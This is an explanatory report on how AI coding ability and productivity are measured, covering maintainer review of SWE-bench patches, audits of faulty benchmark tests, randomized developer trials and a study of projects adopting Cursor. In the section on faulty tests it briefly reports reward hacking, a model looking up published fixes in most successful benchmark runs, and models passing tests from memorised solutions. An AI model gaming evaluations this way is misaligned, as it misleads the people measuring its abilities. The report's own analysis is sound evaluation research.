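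For each patch, the maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. Maintainers also noted how long the review took and how long they would have needed to write the fix themselves. METR's published results don't include these two times, which would show how burdensome the checking was.

METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, or about 32, so part of a merge decision evidently depends on the reviewer. They did not think the rejected patches were bad, since they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average.

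### The adjustment for human patches

To allow for this, METR divides the models' acceptance rates by the human one:

adjusted acceptance = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

A model whose patches maintainers accept on 34% of tasks therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no such correction because all the human patches pass the tests. METR counted any model patch that failed the tests as rejected.

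Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, and the adjustment divides the AI acceptance rate by 0.68. On average, adjusted acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The published counts can be used to check roughly that these two gaps are consistent. Five models attempting 95 tasks make 475 attempts, and 265 passes give a test score of about 56%. Subtracting 34.9 points leaves about 21% accepted, and dividing by 0.68 raises that to 31%, about 25 points below the test score. These figures also imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests.

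Dividing by the baseline assumes that reviewers would be equally strict with any good patch, whoever wrote it. That may not hold, because a maintainer could have recognised a human patch that was already part of the project, which would raise the baseline and make the gap look larger. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include its uncertainty. The true baseline rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would still leave an adjusted gap of about 18 to 30 points.

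The gap also appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. One person reviewed all the Sphinx patches and another reviewed all the pytest patches, so the differences could reflect either the projects' standards or the strictness of individual reviewers.

### Reasons for rejection and the trend over time

Reviewers could reject a patch for one of three main reasons. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The other two were breaking other code while fixing the issue and failing to resolve the issue properly. The last reason is the most surprising, because all these patches had passed tests meant to check that the issue was resolved.

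The reasons reviewers rejected passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found more core failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

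METR then tested whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates was growing by fitting a straight line to each against model release date. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that were state of the art at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), so it could easily be zero or negative.

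That restriction removes only GPT-5, which came out late in the period, passed many tests and did poorly on code quality, so it pulled down the recent end of the acceptance line. Without GPT-5, each line is based on four points. In scikit-learn, the trend ran the other way. METR calls its evidence on the trend weak, and forecasters should not rely on it.

The gap looks larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests determined success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR warns that SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so both numbers are partly extrapolated.

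### One attempt without feedback

Each agent in METR's study submitted one patch and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally read them and send a revised version. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim to have found the upper limit of what the agents can do. In the main result, a rejection for style that an agent could fix in a minute counts the same as a rejection for failing to address the issue.

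METR's reviewers rated how close patches were to being mergeable. If patches rated more than 80% of the way there count as mergeable, the unadjusted gap falls from 34.9 points to 23.8, so roughly a third of it comes from patches that reviewers thought were nearly ready. The rest needed more work, and nobody measured whether the agents could have done it.

The review also differed from everyday practice. Because the code was in an old state, the maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project normally runs on each proposed change. METR instead told them that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents because maintainers often require contributors to supply tests. Epoch AI used a single harness, which it has since replaced. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the new version, from February 2026,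 raised scores significantly. METR guesses that a better harness would raise test scores and acceptance about equally, but it did not test this.

### Evidence from newer models

The newest model in the study is from September 2025, and a commenter in the forum discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the study therefore misses a jump in quality around Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Some maintainers have seen such a change. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library, and writes that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. However, Lamb (2026), writing about the database project Apache DataFusion in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, still sees a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats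 a symptom.

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's design with 2026 models. The nearest thing is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote down what they would require before merging a patch, and spent more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that misses a blocking requirement scores zero. Other requirements, such as readability, only raise or lower the score. The checks also cover whether the patch leaves unrelated files alone and whether the agent's own tests fail on the unrepaired code, as a useful test should.

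One task is to write a helper function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output is the same as if the helper had printed every line, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where the helper sends its text, only the first line of the warning will go to the new place. Under the maintainers' criteria, this is a reason not to merge the patch.

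In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These scores are not merge rates. A blocked patch scores zero and any other patch scores at most 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must have cleared every blocker, and the true share may be much higher. The result can't be compared directly with METR's, because Cognition chose demanding tasks, and tests, scripts and a language model, rather than a maintainer, apply the criteria. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, on many hard tasks, current models evidently miss requirements that maintainers consider essential.

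*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) checked quality more narrowly, by scanning code for likely faults and measuring running time and memory use. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 of 300 SWE-bench tasks and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 tasks that both solved, the newer model's patches were not consistently better, and a comparison of two DeepSeek models gave a similar result. These checks can't detect whether a patch suits a project's design, so a maintainer might still prefer the newer model's patches.

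Acceptance rates in real projects can be much higher than in METR's study. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests it examined, all of which were meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. The two results are compatible because people choose which agent patches to submit and can revise them after reviewers comment, whereas METR counted every attempt on a fixed list of tasks, including those a sensible user would have discarded.

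When contributors filter out few of their bad patches before submitting, maintainers have to do it. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in summer 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and Lamb describes one account that opened 12 in under three hours. An acceptance rate therefore also depends on which patches contributors discarded before review.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

METR took the tests as given and examined what they leave out, whereas OpenAI checked whether the tests were correct. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 of the original tasks. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

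Some SWE-bench tests are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular detail of the solution. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called "get_annotation". That name does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

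The 59.4% applies to tasks that were hard for a good model, which is where most of the faults are likely to be. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark, and any faults in the 362 tasks outside that hard group would raise the share. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The other reason was contamination: models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, and all three could reproduce the human fix or details of the task's wording for some tasks. Contamination can also hide a faulty test. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from Django's later release notes, so it could pass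 a test that a model using only the description should fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate team of engineers, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. It sorts the faults into four main kinds:

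- Overly strict tests demand a specific detail that the task doesn't state, as in the pylint example.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably guess.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The number of tasks counted as faulty depends on the criteria used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned version of SWE-Bench Pro released in October, repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, together 66% of the original. Its 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding which flagged problems were real.

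### Faulty tests and limited tests

The faults that OpenAI found push scores in both directions:

| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Lowers it, because correct patches fail |
| Underspecified or misleading prompts | Lowers it, because the agent can't know what the tests want |
| Low-coverage tests | Raises it, because incomplete patches pass |
| Solutions in the training data | Raises it, because the model can remember the fix |
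| Solutions within reach during the run | Raises it, because the agent can look up the fix |

Retrieving the published fix can be common. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro.

The errors don't simply cancel out. If 200 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, 531 are sound. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some of those will have had tests that were too lenient. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Errors can also change models' rankings. Zhu reports in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that adding tests to SWE-bench tasks changed 24% of the ranks in the leaderboard's top 50.

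OpenAI's findings also suggest that METR may have overestimated the gap. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and when it checked 27 issues, it found only one wrongly rejected fix. But METR did not choose those issues at random, and OpenAI found many more tests that reject good patches. If maintainers would have accepted one in ten of the failing patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18.

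All these faults concern the episode itself. The score is meant to measure whether the patch resolves the issue, and it does so incorrectly. Better tests can fix that. METR's rejections for core failures are the same kind of fault. Rejections for code quality are different, because a test can correctly check what the program does without measuring whether the patch fits the project.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether a patch works and whether it meets a reviewer's requirement. One example is a pull request to Pydantic, a data-checking library. The first version worked, but a reviewer objected that it changed a public interface and would break other people's programs, so the contributor added an optional setting instead. Both versions would pass a test of the new feature. He and colleagues built 303 tasks around objections of this kind, each with one test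 for the function and another for the reviewer's requirement. Four models produced 644 patches that passed the first test, and 221 of these (34%) failed the second. The tasks are artificial, and each contains a requirement that a working patch can violate, so 34% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary projects. The result does show that repairing every faulty test in SWE-bench would not rule out patches that work but violate a reviewer's requirement.

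Reviewers also consider things that code tests cannot cover. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who wanted contributors to explain the reasons for a change, respond to questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. But Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that most pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work had no recorded reason. If a project stored only "merged" or "closed", people reading its records could not tell a wrong fix from a correct one that nobody wanted to maintain.

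A merge is limited evidence of a patch's quality. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), nine of 30 merged fixes that agents wrote to speed up a program brought no significant gain or made it slower. Merged code can also need fixes later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merged pull requests as for human ones in the same projects.

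## A randomized trial of AI coding tools and its troubled repeat

A merged patch may have taken longer to produce with an agent than a person would have needed alone. Checking this requires knowing how long the same work would have taken without AI, which researchers call the counterfactual. A SWE-bench score doesn't include it because the benchmark counts passed tests rather than hours. Usage logs don't include it either, because they cover only work done with the AI.

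METR (2026) tried to estimate the missing half from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which seven of its technical staff produced in one month. METR used a language model to estimate from each transcript how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time the staff spent gave a factor between about 1.5 and 13, depending on the person. METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit. The model's estimates typically differed from human ones by up to a factor of two or three, and people also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a small sample.

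Epoch AI studied the logs of 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days with at least 12 hours of estimated engineering effort rose from 7.3% in late 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calls this suggestive but not causal evidence, because its study also had no comparison with engineers working without AI.

Random assignment provides that comparison. It lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the tool rather than to pre-existing differences, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains. If a coin flip decides which tasks get AI, hard and easy tasks will tend to be split evenly between the two groups. The average time for the tasks without AI then estimates how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken without it.

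### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. On average, the 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

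METR fixed the tasks before the coin flip because AI can inflate other measures of output. A developer with an assistant may write longer code or split one change into three pull requests, and a count of lines or pull requests would rise without any gain in productivity. METR measured hours instead. These included the time developers spent on revisions after review, a step that METR's later study of merge decisions left out. The basic calculation is:

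change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

This simple ratio gave an increase of 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the forecasts. METR therefore fitted an equation that takes the forecast into account:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 otherwise, so b measures the effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast. By this measure, the 136 tasks that allowed AI took 19% longer than the 110 that did not. The confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 2% to 39% longer.

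Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually slowed them down, so their estimate was off by about 39 percentage points. Working only from a description of the trial, economics experts predicted savings of 39% and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

These developers were fairly good at judging time in other respects. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. Their reports of hours worked were also reliable. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% when calculated from their reported hours and 25% when calculated from the length of the recordings. But they misjudged how long the work would have taken under the other condition. A company can therefore trust its developers' timesheets more than their estimates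 of how much time AI has saved them.

Becker and colleagues looked for causes of the slowdown in recordings, interviews and subsets of the tasks. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. When AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They also seemed to lose more time on tasks they already knew well. The subsets are small, so these explanations are tentative, and the researchers warn against applying the 19% slowdown to new projects or unfamiliar code.

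In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, developers with an AI assistant built a simple web server 56% faster. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three earlier field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with AI completed 26% more tasks and the less experienced gained most. Neither result contradicts METR's, because building the web server required no knowledge of an old project, and the field experiments counted completed tasks, which developers can increase by dividing their work into smaller pieces.

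### The repeat in late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as more developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial included 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the 47 new ones came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or recent. METR now paid $50 an hour.

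| Group | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the repeat include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. The swing from 19% longer to 18% shorter may be smaller than it looks, because the second figure covers only the ten of the original 16 developers who agreed to come back, and the two intervals overlap slightly. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analysed METR's public data for all the developers together and found a saving of 6%.

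METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this on conversations with participants and calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest "material acceleration", although it also calls the method unreliable. The more cautious wording fits the intervals better.

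### Tasks and people missing from the trial

Random assignment makes the comparison fair only among the tasks that enter the trial. If the tasks left out differ systematically from those included, using the result to estimate the tools' effect on all of a developer's work introduces selection bias.

Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI had the strongest reason to refuse, so the trial probably missed many of the most enthusiastic AI users. One developer had raised this objection after the first trial, but by the second it was common enough to make recruitment difficult.

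Others took part but held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had done this. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If that estimate was right, AI would have cut the time for each such task by 90%.

An invented example shows the effect on the average. Suppose developers have 100 tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40. If they submit everything, the average saving per task is 30%:

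(60 × 10% + 40 × 60%) / 100 = 30%

Now suppose they withhold half of the second group. The trial receives 80 tasks, and the average falls to 22.5%:

(60 × 10% + 20 × 60%) / 80 = 22.5%

AI is just as useful as before, and the coin flips are just as fair. The average depends on how many of the tasks with large savings go missing:

| Withheld tasks | Tasks in the trial | Measured average saving |
|---|---|---|
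| 0 | 100 | 30% |
| 10 | 90 | 26.7% |
| 20 | 80 | 22.5% |
| 30 | 70 | 17.1% |
| 40 | 60 | 10% |

Recruiting ten times as many developers would not help if they withheld the same kinds of task, because the trial would only give a more precise estimate of 22.5%.

The lower pay probably made both problems worse, since a developer has less reason to work without AI for $50 an hour than for $150. METR believes that higher expectations of AI mattered more. But the pay and the tools both changed between the two trials, so we can't tell from the difference in participation how much each contributed.

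METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true saving. This assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, since its participants expected AI to speed them up and it slowed them down. But developers can misjudge the average saving and still know which tasks benefit more. TFD's analysis offers limited support for this. The measured saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no margin of error.

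TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing work by assuming that half the tasks and developers were absent and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. This raised the estimated saving to 20%. The assumption is deliberately generous. METR reported that 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks, but the share of tasks they withheld is unknown.

### Unfinished tasks and parallel agents

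Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. Unlike withholding, this removes tasks after assignment, and it removes more of them from the no-AI group.

Suppose each group has five tasks that would take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours by hand, an average of 4 hours, and AI cuts every time in half. The true saving is 50%. If developers without AI give up on the ten-hour task, their remaining four tasks average 2.5 hours. The group with AI still averages 2 hours, so the measured saving is only 20%. Adjusting for forecast completion times, as METR did in the first trial, would correct part of this error, but not the part caused by tasks that turn out harder than anyone expected. Unfinished tasks were less of a concern in that trial because the numbers were similar in both groups: developers failed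 to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it. They chose to drop another 24, most often because the task proved too hard, and METR's review found no sign that they did so because AI was allowed or forbidden.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task takes, because a developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. For example, a developer might supervise three agents for two hours and finish three tasks that would each have taken 90 minutes by hand. Counting the full two hours for each task makes AI look 33% slower, while dividing the two hours equally gives 40 minutes per task, 56% less than by hand. The second figure is closer to the truth, because the three tasks would otherwise have taken four and a half hours. The calculation gets harder if one of the three is a no-AI task that the developer does by hand while agents handle the others.

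In METR's transcript study of seven people, the person with the highest savings factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. The sample is too small to show that running more agents caused the larger savings, but the difference suggests that a trial which treats tasks as if developers did them one at a time may miss a large part of the benefit of agents.

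Developers also told METR that the quality of their work sometimes differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. In those cases, the trial compared the time taken to make two different products. The trial also didn't count reviewers' hours, so it would have missed any extra review time the tools caused. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms without random assignment and found that agents increased coding productivity but also lengthened code reviews, so only part of the gain reached the firms' software output.

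### Alternative designs

METR has proposed several ways to continue. Each would deal with some of these problems at a price:

| Design | What it improves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people follow the rules and submit their tasks | Normal working conditions, learning over time and late faults |
| Fixed tasks | Nobody can withhold a task | Developers' own projects and their knowledge of them |
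| Random assignment by developer | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people who refuse, and less statistical power |
| Observation of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | The counterfactual |

Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI gives a trial less statistical power, because people differ so much in speed. Those differences largely cancel out when each developer works both with and without AI. If 28 developers always use AI and 29 never do, a few unusually fast people in one group can hide an effect of AI or make one appear where none exists. The people who rely most on AI would also risk losing it for all their work in the trial instead of half.

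Higher pay might prevent refusals for a while. But as AI improves, a trial must pay for more hours of work without it. A task that takes two hours with an agent and 20 by hand would cost $3,000 in the no-AI group at METR's original rate.

METR has since tried the fixed-task design. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot from November 2026 in which participants had eight hours to make a program that trains a language model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason to refuse. But because the pilot compares one model with another, it can't show how much time either saves over working by hand. It also covers only one task, with a result that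 a computer can measure.

METR's assessment of Anthropic between August and October 2026 was observational, drawing on internal performance data, staffing figures, surveys and about 15 interviews. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but with no randomly chosen group working without AI, that share depends heavily on judgement. Outsiders can't check much of it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

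Questionnaires cost less than trials, but they ask people to estimate AI's effect on their own work, which participants in the first trial got wrong. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

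Gains in speed and value can differ even when everyone answers accurately, because people take on different tasks once AI speeds up some of them. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old list of tasks now takes six hours instead of eight, which makes the engineer 33% faster. The new list would have taken 12 hours without AI, which makes the engineer 50% faster. If the engineer divides the day sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two. METR thinks its trials probably included both old and new kinds of task, so even a perfectly measured time saving would not directly measure the gain in value.

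### Records for a better trial

To estimate the effect of withheld work, METR would have needed a list of every eligible task, which developers filled in before deciding what to submit. Each entry would include the forecasts with and without AI, and a reason if the developer left the task out. In the invented example, such a list would show that half of the 40 tasks with large expected savings were missing. An analyst could then count each of the 20 remaining tasks in that group twice and recover the true average:

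(60 × 10% + 2 × 20 × 60%) / 100 = 30%

This correction works only if the withheld tasks resemble the submitted ones. If developers had withheld all 40, none of them would be available to count twice, but readers would at least know that the result covered 60 of 100 tasks.

To understand refusals, METR would need a similar list of everyone invited, with their current use of AI, the pay offered and any reason they gave for declining. METR could also randomly assign invited developers to different pay rates. If many more accepted at $150 than at $50, low pay would explain part of the loss of participants, but if acceptance rates were nearly the same, attachment to AI would be the likelier cause.

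For parallel work, the record would have to show when each agent was running and which task had the developer's attention, including work outside the trial. It would also have to include unfinished tasks and the hours already spent on them. An analyst could then add up a developer's hours over a whole week, counting each hour once. The afternoon with three agents would appear as two hours of one person's time and three finished tasks, and the analyst wouldn't have to divide the two hours among the tasks.

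## Software projects in the months after adopting Cursor

METR's trials timed individual tasks, so they could not detect harms or benefits that build up in a project over months. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 806 open-source GitHub projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it. Adopters wrote far more code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after the second. By the researchers' main method, the code also became more complex and stayed that way.

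### Dating adoption and choosing comparison projects

No public record lists who uses Cursor, so He and colleagues looked for instruction files that some users save with their project's code. Cursor reads these optional instructions from a file called .cursorrules or a folder called .cursor. The project's history shows when someone first added them, and the researchers took that as the date of adoption. They found such files in 3,306 projects. To exclude toys, coursework and spam, they kept only projects that at least ten GitHub users had starred, which is similar to bookmarking.

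They then looked for projects that had been just as likely to adopt Cursor but had not. For each month, they estimated every candidate's probability of adopting, called a propensity score, from its age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its total activity before that. They matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters that had a similar score and the same main programming language. Looking at the six months separately matters because, of two projects with 20 pull requests in July, one may be growing and the other dying.

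Matching can balance projects only on variables in the data. Two projects with the same history may still have developers who differ in skill or in what they plan to build next.

### Difference-in-differences

Matched projects still differ in size, and activity across GitHub rises and falls. A method called difference-in-differences deals with both problems by comparing changes instead of levels. Here is an invented example:

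| | Lines added in the month before | Lines added in the month after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project that adopts Cursor | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| Matched project | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |

The adopter's output rose by 50%, but the matched project's output rose by 20% without Cursor. If the adopter would also have grown by 20%, it would have written 2,400 lines. The estimated effect of Cursor is therefore 3,000 / 2,400 = 1.25, an increase of 25%. In logarithms, this is a difference between two differences:

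(log 3,000 − log 2,000) − (log 1,200 − log 1,000) = log 1.25

He and colleagues had monthly data from January 2024 to August 2025, and projects adopted Cursor at different times. A project that adopted in March 2025 could therefore serve as a comparison for earlier adopters until then. Using only the months without Cursor, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

expected log outcome = project's usual level + effect of the calendar month + adjustments

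The adjustments cover the project's size, age, contributors, new stars and new issues. The equation predicts what each adopter would have done without Cursor. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted values.

This comparison works only if, without Cursor, adopters and comparison projects would have changed in the same way on average, which researchers call the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Cursor, but He and colleagues checked whether the two groups were already diverging between six and two months before adoption, and found no statistically significant sign of it in any outcome. They left out the month just before adoption because developers may have tried Cursor before saving a rules file.

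The check can't detect a difference that begins at the same time as adoption. Suppose the adopter in the example was about to build a large new feature and would have written 3,000 lines anyway. Cursor's true effect would be zero, but the project would still pass the check because its earlier months would look normal. Developers may well set up a new tool when they start a big piece of work, so the first-month results are less trustworthy than the later ones. Random assignment would avoid this problem.

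### Results by month

In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added nearly four times as many lines of code as predicted (281% more), with estimates ranging from three to five times across different versions of the analysis. They also made 55% more commits (saved batches of changes) than predicted. In the second month, the gains fell to 48% for lines and 15% for commits. After that, neither measure was significantly above its predicted level. Across all the months after adoption, lines added averaged 28.6% above the predicted level and commits 2.6%, though the increase in commits could easily be due to chance.

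He and colleagues measured quality with SonarQube, which examines code without running it. It warns of likely bugs, security problems and departures from good practice, and calculates cognitive complexity, a score meant to reflect how hard code is to understand. After adoption, a project's total warnings were 30.3% higher than predicted and its total complexity was 41.6% higher. Both remained elevated over the six months the researchers charted. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

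A company that ran a four-week pilot would have seen mainly the surge in output. The 28.6% average conceals that surge.

Many of the new warnings were minor. In one sample, warnings about names rose from 12 to 33 per project per month, while security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8. The researchers describe this sample as unsuitable for causal claims.

### Complexity and later slowdown

He and colleagues used a separate model to test whether the accumulated warnings and complexity slowed later work. The influence can run both ways, because a burst of coding may raise complexity and complexity may then make coding slower. Their model predicts the lines added in the next month from current complexity, recent output, project size and whether the project had adopted Cursor. To separate the two directions, it uses complexity from earlier months as a stand-in for current complexity. This assumes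 that the old values affect output only through the current one. The central part of the equation is:

log(lines added next month) = −0.718 × log(complexity) + other terms

Doubling complexity multiplies the next month's lines by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, a fall of 39%. Doubling warnings, which have a coefficient of −0.588, reduces lines by 33%. The paper reports falls of 64.5% and 50.3%, but these appear to be the gains in lines from halving complexity or warnings, since 2^0.718 is 1.645 and 2^0.588 is 1.503.

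At this rate, the 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce lines added by about 22%, and the 30.3% rise in warnings would reduce them by about 14%. The two figures come from separate models and overlap, so they can't be added. Neither is large enough to explain why the gain disappeared. In the same models, adopting Cursor multiplies output by about 2.8, and complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel that.

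He et al. reach a similar conclusion and suggest that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. In months when developers edited Cursor's rules files, output was still above its predicted level. This fits the suggested explanation, but developers are also more likely to edit the rules in months when they are busy with the project.

The estimated decline in quality is also smaller in the model. With project size held constant, Cursor has no significant effect on warnings and raises complexity by 9%, so much of the increase in warnings may have come from added code. A team that tracks only total warnings can't tell whether its code is getting worse or just longer, so it should also record warnings per thousand lines.

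### Weaknesses in the evidence

The estimates of quality depend heavily on the statistical method. In an appendix, He and colleagues repeat the analysis with two alternatives:

| Outcome | Main method | One regression for all months | Separate estimates by adoption month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (not significant) |

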